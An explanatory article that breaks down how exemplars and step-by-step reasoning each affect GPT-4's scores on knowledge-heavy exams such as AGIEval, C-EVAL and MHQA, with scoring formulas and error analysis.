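# Few-Shot Chain-of-Thought and Zero-Shot Prompting of GPT-4 on Knowledge-Intensive Questions

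## The two prompts, and how factual answers are scored

GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and writes a continuation. It can draw only on the prompt and what it learned in training, so asking for the same fact in different ways can produce different answers. On a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers), changing the prompt can change the score by tens of points.

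In zero-shot prompting, the model gets the question, perhaps with a line of instructions, but no solved examples. In few-shot prompting, a few solved examples, called exemplars, come before the question. If the exemplars spell out the reasoning behind each answer, the model usually writes out its own reasoning before answering. This written reasoning is called a chain of thought (CoT), and the method is called few-shot chain-of-thought prompting. In direct answering, the model gives its answer without writing out any reasoning first.

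### One question, four prompts

A prompt can use exemplars, reasoning, both or neither, which makes four possible prompts. The table below shows all four for a question about a painting, shortened from a question in the quiz collection TriviaQA that appears in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020).

| Prompt | Text that the model receives |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Answer the question. Question: Which artist painted *Nude Descending a Staircase*? Answer: |
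| Zero-shot CoT | Answer the question. Question: Which artist painted *Nude Descending a Staircase*? Answer: Let's think step by step. |
| Few-shot | Answer the question. Question: Who played Tess on *Touched by an Angel*? Answer: The answer is Della Reese. Question: What is the capital of Finland? Answer: The answer is Helsinki. Question: Which artist painted *Nude Descending a Staircase*? Answer: |
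| Few-shot CoT | Answer the question. Question: Who played Tess on *Touched by an Angel*? Answer: *Touched by an Angel* is a television series about angels who help people. Tess is their supervisor, and Della Reese played her. The answer is Della Reese. Question: What is the capital of Finland? Answer: Finland's capital is also its largest city, on the Gulf of Finland. The answer is Helsinki. Question: Which artist painted *Nude Descending a Staircase*? Answer: |

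The exemplars show the form of a good answer, which is a name with nothing after it. Neither is related to Marcel Duchamp, who painted the picture.

A paper that sets few-shot CoT against zero-shot compares the last row with the first, and so changes two things at once. The gap is the effect of the exemplars plus the effect of the reasoning:

$$S_{\text{few-shot CoT}} - S_{\text{zero-shot}} = (S_{\text{few-shot}} - S_{\text{zero-shot}}) + (S_{\text{few-shot CoT}} - S_{\text{few-shot}})$$

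Here $S$ is the score under each prompt. Calculating the two terms on the right takes more than the two end scores. It requires a four-prompt comparison, in which the same model answers the same questions under all four prompts. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) ran one in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, using two sets of arithmetic word problems. They tested text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4, and their few-shot prompts had eight exemplars.

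| Prompt | MultiArith, accuracy (%) | GSM8K, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Few-shot | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Few-shot CoT | 93.0 | 48.7 |

On MultiArith the full gap is 75.3 points. Adding exemplars first gains 16.1 points, and then adding reasoning gains the other 59.2. In the opposite order, reasoning adds 61.0 and exemplars add 14.3. The splits differ slightly because the gain from exemplars can depend on whether the model is already reasoning, but in both orders most of the gain on these problems comes from the reasoning.

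One would expect that in arithmetic. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the same model's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6% when Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the zero-shot prompt.

Their zero-shot baseline also depended heavily on the wording of the cue that asks for the final answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each need several facts, zero-shot prompting scored 12.7% with one cue and 54.3% with another, the plain "The answer is". Zero-shot CoT scored 54.8% and 52.3% with the same two cues, so adding reasoning raised the score by 42 points with the first cue and lowered it by 2 with the second. A low zero-shot score can mean that the model failed to answer in the expected form, so a four-prompt comparison is only clean if every prompt uses the same cue.

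### Where the prompts came from

Few-shot prompting became standard with GPT-3, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2020. Before then, researchers usually prepared a language model for a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of examples to change its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Brown and colleagues left the parameters unchanged and put the examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 of them. They defined one-shot prompting as giving the model a single example and zero-shot prompting as giving it only an instruction.

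On TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. These scores are not strictly comparable, because the few-shot score comes from the benchmark's official test server and the other two come from its public development set. The choice of set can matter a lot. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) reports that Google's T5 model scored 42.3% on the development set and 50.1% on the test set, though the model had a larger training set for the second score. This 7.8-point difference is larger than GPT-3's 6.9-point gain from zero-shot to few-shot.

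On WebQuestions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, accuracy rose much more, from 14.4% zero-shot to 41.5% few-shot. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions or the style of their answers were unfamiliar to GPT-3, and that the exemplars let it adapt. Examples also helped on LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, because a prompt without them doesn't make clear that the answer should be exactly one word. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% zero-shot to 86.4% few-shot, although it was lower with one example than with none.

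In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote eight exemplars by hand, each with the reasoning steps that lead to its answer, and compared them with ordinary few-shot prompting. Both prompts contained exemplars, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K more than doubled for the largest versions of GPT and Google's PaLM. The gains appeared only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more, and on single-step problems they were very small or negative.

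One control experiment by Wei and colleagues bears on factual questions. It tested whether a chain of thought helps simply because writing about a topic helps the model recall relevant knowledge. They had the model write its reasoning after the answer, and its GSM8K score dropped to about the level of direct answering. The reasoning steps themselves therefore seem to produce the gain, at least for arithmetic. The experiment doesn't show whether the same holds for fact recall (producing a stored fact when asked).

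Wei and colleagues did not report zero-shot scores. Kojima and colleagues did so a few months later and found that a model can produce reasoning without exemplars. Their method calls the model twice. The first prompt ends with "Let's think step by step" and yields the reasoning. The second repeats the first prompt and the reasoning, adds a cue such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and yields the answer. Few-shot prompting needs only one call because the exemplars already show how an answer should end.

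### Knowledge-intensive questions

A knowledge-intensive question is difficult mainly because it requires knowing facts rather than calculating. In *KILT*, a collection of eleven datasets of this kind, Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020) count a task as knowledge-intensive if even a human would need access to a large body of information to do it. The painting question meets this test, but a word problem about apples does not, since everything needed to solve it is in the problem.

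Roberts and colleagues compare the two ways of asking such questions to closed-book and open-book exams. In the closed-book setting, the model answers from what it has stored in its parameters. In the open-book setting, it can also consult documents or search results. Petroni and colleagues found that on TriviaQA, BART scored 32.4% without documents, while RAG, a system that first looks up Wikipedia passages, scored 71.3%. *NanoKnow* (2026) reported much higher scores for every version of the small open model nanochat when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

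A few-shot prompt is still closed-book as long as its examples use other questions. If the prompt includes retrieved passages, the score also depends on the quality of the search, so it no longer measures the model's own knowledge.

### Accuracy, exact match and the two kinds of F1

Accuracy is the plainest measure:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of questions answered correctly}}{\text{number of questions}}$$

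It suits multiple-choice questions, where a program only has to check whether the model picked the right letter.

Free-text answers are harder to check, because "Marcel Duchamp." and "marcel duchamp" are different strings. The usual remedy is to normalise both the model's answer and the reference answer: a program puts them in lower case and strips out punctuation, extra spaces and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) is then the share of answers identical to a reference:

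$$\text{EM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{r \in R_i} \mathbf{1}\big[\,n(a_i) = n(r)\,\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $a_i$ the model's answer to question $i$, $R_i$ the set of accepted references, $n$ the normalisation, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It suits names, dates and other short answers.

Exact match rejects many correct answers. Roberts and colleagues hand-checked 150 answers that it had marked wrong on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. They found that 93 (62%) were wrong. Of the rest, 20 were right but phrased differently (one gave an actress's full name where the reference had "kate mulgrew"), 20 were right but missing from the references, and 17 belonged to questions that nobody could answer without more context.

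Token F1 gives partial credit. It treats the normalised answer and the reference as bags of tokens, here roughly words, and counts the ones they share:

$$P = \frac{\text{shared tokens}}{\text{tokens in the answer}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{shared tokens}}{\text{tokens in the reference}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, and $F_1$ is their harmonic mean, or zero if no token matches. Where a question has several references, the best score counts, and the benchmark score is the average over all questions. The definition goes back to *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark. With "Marcel Duchamp" as the only reference, it works out like this:

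| Answer | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| marcel duchamp. | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Duchamp | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| The French artist Marcel Duchamp | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Marcel Proust | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

TriviaQA reduces the problem in the second row by accepting many aliases, including "Duchamp" and his pseudonym "R. Mutt". Aliases don't help with the last row, where a wrong answer gets half marks for sharing a first name with the correct one. Token F1 suits answers of several words that people might reasonably phrase in different ways. But it measures overlap, not correctness, and an answer's length can also affect it, so it is best read alongside exact match. Human answers on *SQuAD* scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, a gap that arose mostly because people disagreed about which inessential words to include.

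Testers extract the final answer from a chain of thought before scoring, because the extra words would lower the score. A 20-word chain that contains both words of the correct answer, "Marcel Duchamp", has a precision of only 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18. *BOS Summary* (2026), for instance, scores only the text after the marker "Answer:". If the model omits the marker, or the program looks for it in the wrong place, the prompt loses points for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge.

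Macro-F1 shares a name with token F1 but measures something else. It is for classification, where every item belongs to one of a few classes, such as a diagnosis or a verdict on a claim. For each class $c$, precision is the share of items the model put in that class that belong there, and recall is the share of items belonging there that the model found. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the class scores:

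$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c+R_c}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. As *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) points out, the average is unweighted, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Suppose 90 of 100 claims are true and a model calls every one of them true. Its accuracy is 90%, but its F1 is 0.95 on the true claims and 0 on the false ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.47.

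Papers use "macro-averaged F1" for different calculations. *SQuAD* uses the term for token F1 averaged over questions. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use for averaging over classes. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, and the other averages precision and recall over the classes before taking their harmonic mean. Their results can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a macro-F1 score reported without its formula is hard to compare with other scores.

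### Which model "GPT-4" is

"GPT-4" can mean the model released in March 2023 or a family of models. OpenAI sells access through an API, which lets other people's programs use the models. It offers each model there as one or more snapshots, which are dated versions that don't change. The release dates below come from endoflife.date, an independent site that tracks how long software remains available.

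| Model | Released | Snapshots | OpenAI's API in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | gpt-4-0314, gpt-4-0613 | Both shut down |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | gpt-4-1106-preview, gpt-4-0125-preview, gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | All shut down |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | gpt-4o-2024-05-13, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | First shut down; other two run until 14 January 2027 |
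| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Runs until 14 January 2027 |

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, gpt-4-0314 and the two Turbo previews were shut down on 26 March 2026, and the shutdown date for gpt-4-0613, the last Turbo snapshot, and the first GPT-4o snapshot was 23 October. The January date for the rest comes from OpenAI's current list of upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI says it can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model, but most researchers can no longer rerun published experiments on the original GPT-4 through the standard API.

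Many papers give only a name such as "gpt-4" or "gpt-4o", which points to a snapshot of the model that isn't always the newest. A developer's table in the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice* shows "gpt-4o" pointing to the August 2024 version even after the November version was released.

All the models in the table answer directly unless the prompt gets them to reason first. The leading models of late 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, are reasoning models, trained to write a chain of thought by default before they answer. OpenAI had already advised users of gpt-4-0314 to move to GPT-5, a reasoning model, or to GPT-4.1 for tasks that need speed and no reasoning. A bare question to a reasoning model is a zero-shot prompt, but the model still reasons before it answers, so its score should be compared with GPT-4's zero-shot CoT score unless the tester has turned reasoning off.

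## School and law exams: GPT-4 under all four prompts

Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 under four prompts in *AGIEval*, using questions from real exams. Their benchmark has 20 tasks and 8,062 questions, all multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank, because a program can't reliably mark essays. Many come from the Gaokao, the college entrance exam that about 12 million Chinese students take each year. Others come from the American SAT, law school admission tests, mathematics competitions, and China's civil service and lawyer qualification exams.

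Five of the tasks depend mainly on knowledge. Four are Gaokao subjects (geography, history, biology and chemistry), and the fifth is JEC-QA-KD, the part of the Chinese lawyer exam that tests legal knowledge rather than case analysis. SAT-Math and AQuA-RAT, two mathematics tasks in English, are useful for contrast. AQuA-RAT is a set of algebra word problems from graduate admission tests.

### How the prompts worked

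Each few-shot prompt had five exemplars from the same exam. Zhong and colleagues drew these at random from questions of medium length and kept them out of the test set.

Zero-shot CoT used the two-call method of Kojima and colleagues, with "The answer is:" as the cue for the final answer. Few-shot CoT used a single call.

Human experts wrote the exemplar explanations for the Gaokao and the SAT, and AQuA-RAT comes with its own worked solutions. For the law questions, ChatGPT generated an explanation from each question and its correct answer, so GPT-4 was imitating the reasoning of a weaker model, which scored 21.1% on JEC-QA-KD zero-shot.

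Every run used a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. This removes most of the chance variation between runs, but it doesn't show how much the scores would change with five different exemplars.

### The scores, and how the gap divides

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in per cent. The average gives each of the five knowledge subjects equal weight.

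| Task | Questions | Zero-shot | Zero-shot CoT | Few-shot | Few-shot CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 199 | 76.9 | 72.4 | 75.9 | 76.4 |
| History | 243 | 77.4 | 76.5 | 77.8 | 78.2 |
| Biology | 210 | 75.7 | 71.9 | 80.0 | 72.9 |
| Chemistry | 207 | 51.7 | 52.2 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| Legal knowledge (JEC-QA-KD) | 1,000 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 41.3 | 40.4 |
| **Average of the five** | | **63.0** | **61.0** | **65.9** | **64.4** |
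| SAT-Math | 220 | 64.6 | 95.0 | 71.8 | 89.6 |
| AQuA-RAT | 254 | 40.6 | 73.2 | 50.8 | 74.0 |

On the knowledge subjects, few-shot CoT beats zero-shot by 1.4 points, but the gain does not come from step-by-step reasoning. Few-shot without reasoning scored highest of the four prompts, and zero-shot CoT scored lowest. Each gap splits into an exemplar effect and a reasoning effect as follows, in percentage points.

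| Task | Adding exemplars | Then adding reasoning | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | −1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| History | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Biology | +4.3 | −7.1 | −2.8 |
| Chemistry | +2.9 | −0.5 | +2.4 |
| Legal knowledge | +7.9 | −0.9 | +7.0 |
| **Average of the five** | **+2.9** | **−1.5** | **+1.4** |
| SAT-Math | +7.2 | +17.8 | +25.0 |
| AQuA-RAT | +10.2 | +23.2 | +33.4 |

Taking the steps in the opposite order gives a similar result for the knowledge subjects. Reasoning lowers the score by 2.0 points, and exemplars then raise it by 3.4.

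Each effect depends heavily on a single subject. Without law, zero-shot and few-shot CoT tie at 70.4%, so the whole 1.4-point gain comes from the law questions. Removing biology shrinks the loss from reasoning to 0.1 points. If every question counted equally, law would make up more than half of the total and the 1.4-point gain would grow to 3.8 points.

On SAT-Math, by contrast, asking for reasoning raised GPT-4's zero-shot score from 64.6% to 95.0%. This fits the finding of *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) that CoT helps mainly with mathematics and formal logic. Adding exemplars to the CoT prompt lowered the score by 5.4 points. The gains in mathematics also help raise the benchmark's overall average from 59.2% with few-shot prompting to 61.3% with few-shot CoT, so the average hides the loss on the knowledge subjects.

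Language could account for some of the contrast, since the five knowledge subjects are in Chinese and the two mathematics tasks are in English. Zhong and colleagues found signs of this in LogiQA, a set of logic questions in both languages. Zero-shot CoT raised GPT-4's score by 8.5 points on the English version and lowered it by 1.3 on the Chinese original. But language can't be the whole explanation, because CoT also helped on some exams in Chinese. Few-shot CoT beat plain few-shot prompting by 11.0 points on Gaokao physics and by 9.1 on the multiple-choice Gaokao mathematics questions.

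Zhong and colleagues suggest that reasoning can lower a score because the model sometimes writes a misleading explanation and then follows it. They asked experts to examine 100 wrong answers per task from ChatGPT, which reasoned without exemplars. ChatGPT usually understood the question but had trouble recalling specialist facts in law, biology and physics. In one biology answer, the explanation swapped labelled amino acids for labelled tRNA, the molecule that carries them, and the rest of the argument went wrong. GPT-4 may make this kind of mistake less often, but such mistakes would be consistent with its drop in biology. Poor exemplars are a less likely cause of that drop, because human experts wrote the biology explanations.

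### How much of this could be chance

An exam is a sample of the questions that somebody could have asked, so each score has a standard error:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy as a fraction and $n$ the number of questions. For geography, with $p = 0.769$ and $n = 199$, this gives 3.0 points. The other school subjects have standard errors between 2.7 and 3.5 points, and law, with 1,000 questions, has one of 1.5.

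The five-subject average has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the scores under two prompts were independent, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. The 1.4-point gap and the 1.5-point loss from reasoning are both smaller than that, and the 2.9-point gain from exemplars is only 1.6 times as large. The true standard error of the difference is probably smaller, because GPT-4 answered the same questions under each prompt, but calculating it requires a paired test on the individual answers.

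Reasoning raised SAT-Math scores by 30 points, more than eight times the standard error of that gain. Exemplars raised scores on these law questions by 7.9 points, nearly four times the standard error. The evidence that reasoning hurts on knowledge questions is much weaker.

### What the exemplars may have taught

The gain on law may come mostly from learning the answer format rather than from legal knowledge. According to the *AGIEval* project page, JEC-QA questions could have more than one correct option until version 1.1 of the benchmark. A model that always picks a single letter gets every multi-answer question wrong, however much law it knows. Exemplars with several letters in the answer would have shown the model that it could pick more than one.

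The project's later results suggest otherwise. In version 1.1, every multiple-choice question has a single answer, yet exemplars still raised GPT-4o's average across all tasks from 62.3% to 69.0%. That average doesn't separate out the law questions, so it doesn't show what happened on them.

Alternatively, exemplars may make stored facts easier to retrieve. *RoleEval* (2023), a test of knowledge about celebrities and fictional characters, reports that five exemplars about unrelated characters improved GPT-4's results, and conjectures that they help activate what the model already knows. These exemplars can't supply missing facts, but they do show the expected form of an answer, so the result fits either explanation.

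One odd result in AGIEval suggests that exemplars help GPT-4 with the form of its answer. Zhong and colleagues also ran the SAT reading questions with the passages removed, leaving only the question and options. GPT-4 scored 51.0% zero-shot but only 25.2% with zero-shot CoT, about what random guessing would give. With exemplars, it scored 63.6% without reasoning and 62.6% with it. Perhaps GPT-4, when prompted to explain its answer, responded that the passage was missing instead of choosing an option. The exemplars would have shown that it should choose one anyway.

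### Problems with the conditions themselves

Zhong and colleagues accessed GPT-4 through the chat version of OpenAI's interface, the only version available for it at the time. They warn that a model used this way may write out reasoning even if the prompt doesn't ask for it. If GPT-4 did so, its zero-shot scores are partly CoT scores, and some of the apparent benefit of exemplars may come from discouraging that reasoning. This can't have happened often on SAT-Math, because asking for reasoning added 30 points there. Comparing the two few-shot prompts is a safer way to measure the effect of reasoning, because exemplars with bare answers steer the model towards answering directly.

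The results on MATH, a set of 1,000 competition problems, are harder to explain. Exemplars sharply lowered GPT-4's score there, with or without reasoning.

| Model on MATH | Zero-shot | Zero-shot CoT | Few-shot | Few-shot CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.7 | 47.7 | 15.1 | 25.3 |
| ChatGPT | 26.4 | 31.9 | 14.8 | 30.1 |

Unprompted reasoning could explain the drop from 35.7% to 15.1%, if the exemplars stopped it, but not the drop from 47.7% to 25.3%, because GPT-4 was reasoning under both prompts. The interface may be the cause. For GPT-4, Zhong and colleagues had to present each exemplar as an earlier turn in a conversation, and they found that chat models had trouble following the pattern. They ran ChatGPT's few-shot tests through an older interface that continues a text, and its few-shot CoT score was only 1.8 points below its zero-shot CoT score. This suggests that the chat format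 hurt GPT-4, but the paper doesn't establish the cause. If it did, it may also have lowered GPT-4's few-shot scores on other exams, though probably by less where the answer is just a letter.

GPT-4 may also have seen some of the questions during training. Zhong and colleagues checked this with Gaokao questions from 2022, after the model's training data ended. Zero-shot accuracy was 73.0% in geography and 77.6% in biology, close to the scores on the full sets. In chemistry it was 42.2%, against 51.7% on the full set, but with only 64 questions the standard error is about 6 points. The check covered only the zero-shot prompt, so it doesn't show whether memorised answers affected the gaps between prompts.

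### Two other sets of Chinese exams

Two similar benchmarks offer a check on these results. *C-EVAL* (Huang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) has 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects, from middle school to professional exams. The questions come mostly from mock and local exams, which are less likely than national ones to be in a model's training data. *E-EVAL* (Hou, Ao and colleagues, 2024) does much the same for primary and secondary school, with 4,351 questions in 23 subjects. Both teams tested GPT-4 zero-shot, with five exemplars, and with five exemplars that included reasoning. Neither team reports zero-shot CoT results, and Huang and colleagues explain that they often couldn't extract a clear answer from the output.

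C-EVAL has close counterparts to all five knowledge subjects: four high school subjects and a legal qualification exam. Each C-EVAL question has exactly one correct option, which avoids the problem with AGIEval's law questions.

| Questions | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Few-shot CoT | Effect of exemplars | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval, five knowledge subjects | 63.0 | 65.9 | 64.4 | +2.9 | −1.5 |
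| C-EVAL, the matching five | 63.9 | 64.4 | 62.6 | +0.5 | −1.9 |
| C-EVAL, all 52 subjects | 66.4 | 68.7 | 68.3 | +2.3 | −0.4 |
| E-EVAL, all 23 subjects | 70.5 | 73.8 | 67.4 | +3.3 | −6.4 |

In every row, adding exemplars raises GPT-4's score, and then adding chain-of-thought reasoning lowers it. But few-shot CoT scores 1.4 points higher than zero-shot in AGIEval and 1.4 points lower on the five matching subjects in C-EVAL. So there is no good evidence that few-shot CoT beats zero-shot prompting on knowledge exams like these.

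Law accounts for much of the difference. On C-EVAL's legal qualification exam, GPT-4 scored 55.3% zero-shot and 54.4% with exemplars, so the large gain seen in AGIEval does not appear here. On a separate set of college law questions, exemplars raised its score from 56.1% to 60.6%. Adding reasoning lowered both scores by about 6 points. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 draft the explanations in their exemplars and corrected them by hand, so ChatGPT's explanations can't have caused this drop.

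Even within C-EVAL, chain-of-thought prompting helped in subjects where answers have to be worked out. It raised GPT-4's few-shot score from 50.6% to 60.2% in college physics and from 53.6% to 62.0% in probability and statistics.

The 6.4-point loss in E-EVAL is harder to interpret. GPT-4's average on the 13 arts subjects fell from 78.0% to 73.2%, and the overall averages imply that its science score fell further, from about 68% to 60%. Hou and colleagues argue that arts questions seldom need step-by-step reasoning and that extra steps can mislead a model. That could explain the drop in arts, but reasoning should help most in science. Part of the loss may come from scoring. The scoring program picked out each answer by matching patterns in the text, and a long explanation that discusses every option gives it more chances to pick the wrong letter.

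### Repeating the comparison on newer models

Inspect Evals' *AGIEval* page documents a version of the benchmark with separate settings for exemplars and reasoning, so a tester can run all four prompts on a current model. This version covers only the English tasks, so repeating the knowledge comparison would require the Chinese questions from the original project.

Prompts can also make less difference with newer models, which already score close to the maximum on some benchmarks. One is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions meant to be hard to answer even with a search engine. On 1 September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the top score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, 95.45%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 95.20%. Vals AI, which runs its own tests of models, no longer tries new ones on this benchmark because scores have levelled off near the top. A better prompt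 could add less than 5 points to the leading score, however much it might have helped GPT-4.

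## Mental health questions: factual and diagnostic items compared

An exam subject's average score combines questions that only require recalling a fact with questions that require some reasoning, so it can't show how a model does on each kind. In *MHQA*, Racha, Joshi and colleagues (2025) sorted mental health questions into four types and tested GPT-4o and three other language models on each, using zero-shot and few-shot CoT prompting. GPT-4o did slightly worse with few-shot CoT on every type.

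### The questions

Racha and colleagues collected about 471,000 abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, turned suitable abstracts into multiple-choice questions with one correct and three wrong options, and chose each question's type. The full set has about 58,600 questions on anxiety, depression, trauma and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). The scores below come from MHQA-Gold, a subset of 2,475 questions whose answers psychologists checked. The examples are reworded.

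| Type | Asks about | Questions | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid | A concrete fact | 324 | Which SSRI antidepressant can treat social anxiety in someone with pervasive developmental disorder? | Fluvoxamine |
| Diagnostic | Causes or underlying factors | 879 | Which factor is linked to cognitive problems in people with both major depression and type 2 diabetes? | Vascular dysfunction |
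| Prognostic | Future outcomes | 558 | Which model describes a stepwise progression from chronic risk factors to imminent suicide risk? | Narrative-Crisis Model |
| Preventive | Ways to avoid or reduce a problem | 714 | How might a mother's OCD during pregnancy affect the brain of the fetus? | By increasing inflammation |

These question types don't cleanly separate recall from reasoning. The diagnostic example asks for a published association, which a model either knows or has to guess. It doesn't describe a patient or ask for a diagnosis. The prognostic example asks for the name of a theory. In the preventive example, a model could rule out two of the wrong options without knowing the research, because they say that the mother's OCD would reduce her anxiety or improve her mental health.

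Two psychologists checked each answer that GPT-4o-mini proposed, and a third settled disagreements. The first two accepted 97.0% and 97.9% of the answers, though seeing the proposed answer first may have swayed them. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.44. Each disputed 2 to 3% of the answers, which is more than some of the prompt effects below.

### Scores by type

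With the zero-shot prompt, the model had to pick an option and then justify it, which counts as direct answering because the answer came first. The few-shot CoT prompt included three handwritten exemplars, each containing an analysis of what the question required, arguments for or against every option, and then a choice. The comparison therefore changes exemplars and reasoning together, and Racha and colleagues did not test either change alone.

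The table gives accuracy in per cent, zero-shot and then with few-shot CoT. The last row gives the overall F1.

| Type | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid | 74.0 → 72.2 | 64.5 → 67.5 | 58.3 → 57.9 | 61.8 → 44.8 |
| Diagnostic | 76.6 → 75.9 | 66.8 → 67.5 | 61.6 → 63.2 | 65.8 → 47.7 |
| Prognostic | 87.2 → 85.3 | 79.7 → 78.3 | 69.0 → 73.2 | 76.6 → 56.7 |
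| Preventive | 80.6 → 79.6 | 75.4 → 71.8 | 65.2 → 67.4 | 72.7 → 50.9 |
| **All questions** | **79.9 → 78.6** | **71.9 → 71.2** | **63.9 → 66.0** | **69.7 → 50.3** |
| All questions, F1 | 79.8 → 78.6 | 71.7 → 71.2 | 63.6 → 66.0 | 69.6 → 50.4 |

F1 adds little information beyond accuracy here, because the two differ by at most 0.3 points in every overall score. F1 is presumably averaged over the four answer positions.

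Step-by-step reasoning did not consistently help more with diagnostic questions than with factoid ones. Diagnostic questions had the better result in GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, while factoid questions did in GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The differences are also small in absolute terms. GPT-4o's drop on factoid questions was about six questions out of 324, and GPT-3.5's gain was about ten.

With few-shot CoT, Llama 3.1 gained 2.1 points in accuracy and 2.4 in F1 overall, but almost all of the gain came from depression questions, where accuracy rose from 53.2% to 65.3%. Accuracy rose by 1.7 points on anxiety and fell on OCD and trauma. The zero-shot score on depression was 12 points below the model's next-lowest topic, and no other model had a similar gap. Something may have gone wrong in that run, such as answers that the scoring program couldn't read, so the overall gain may not be evidence that few-shot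 CoT helps a small model.

Llama 3's sharp drop in performance probably has little to do with its knowledge of mental health. Racha and colleagues read its responses and found that it had trouble following the method shown in the exemplars.

### Corrected and broken answers

Racha and colleagues also compared the two prompts question by question. A corrected answer is one that was wrong zero-shot and right with few-shot CoT. A broken answer is the reverse. With $c$ corrected answers, $b$ broken answers and $n$ questions,

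$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \text{share of answers that changed} = \frac{c+b}{n}$$

The change in accuracy can be near zero either because few answers changed or because many changed from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right. The second formula distinguishes these cases. It counts only changes between right and wrong, so it misses a switch from one wrong option to another.

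| Model | Wrong zero-shot | Corrected | Right zero-shot | Broken | Net | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 499 | 89 | 1,974 | 120 | −31 | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 696 | 252 | 1,779 | 270 | −18 | 21.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 895 | 374 | 1,579 | 325 | +49 | 28.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 751 | 238 | 1,723 | 713 | −475 | 38.4% |

GPT-3.5 changed two and a half times as many answers as GPT-4o, but its accuracy changed less, partly because gains on some question types offset losses on others. Multiplying each type's change in accuracy by its number of questions gives a net gain of about 16 right answers on factoid and diagnostic questions and a net loss of about 34 on prognostic and preventive ones. Someone who cared only about factoid questions might prefer the new prompt, even though average accuracy fell.

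The counts also show why a new prompt can easily lower a strong model's accuracy. GPT-4o corrected 18% of its wrong answers and changed only 6% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still fell because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. To stay at about 80% accuracy, a model has to correct wrong answers at four times the rate at which it changes right ones to wrong.

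Racha and colleagues suggest that with so few exemplars, a model may apply their method to questions that it doesn't suit. That could explain some broken answers. But some answers might also change if a tester ran the same prompt twice, and with four options a different guess is sometimes right by luck. Repeating the zero-shot run would give a baseline for how many changes to expect without a new prompt. (The two counts also feed a significance test, covered in "How to report a prompting gain".)

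### Pinocchio: subtle errors and changing facts

*Do Large Language Models Know About Facts?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced Pinocchio, a benchmark that allows a closer look at the same problem. Its 20,713 questions come from fact-checking datasets, and the model answers "Yes", "No" or "Not Sure Enough". The paper doesn't cover GPT-4, but it reports GPT-3.5 scores for all four prompts, averaged over three runs.

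| Type of fact | Zero-shot | Zero-shot CoT | Few-shot | Few-shot CoT | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (claims written or altered to mislead) | 62.3 | 59.8 | 61.2 | 67.4 | +5.1 |
| Real-world (claims spread online) | 46.1 | 44.8 | 48.9 | 50.4 | +4.3 |
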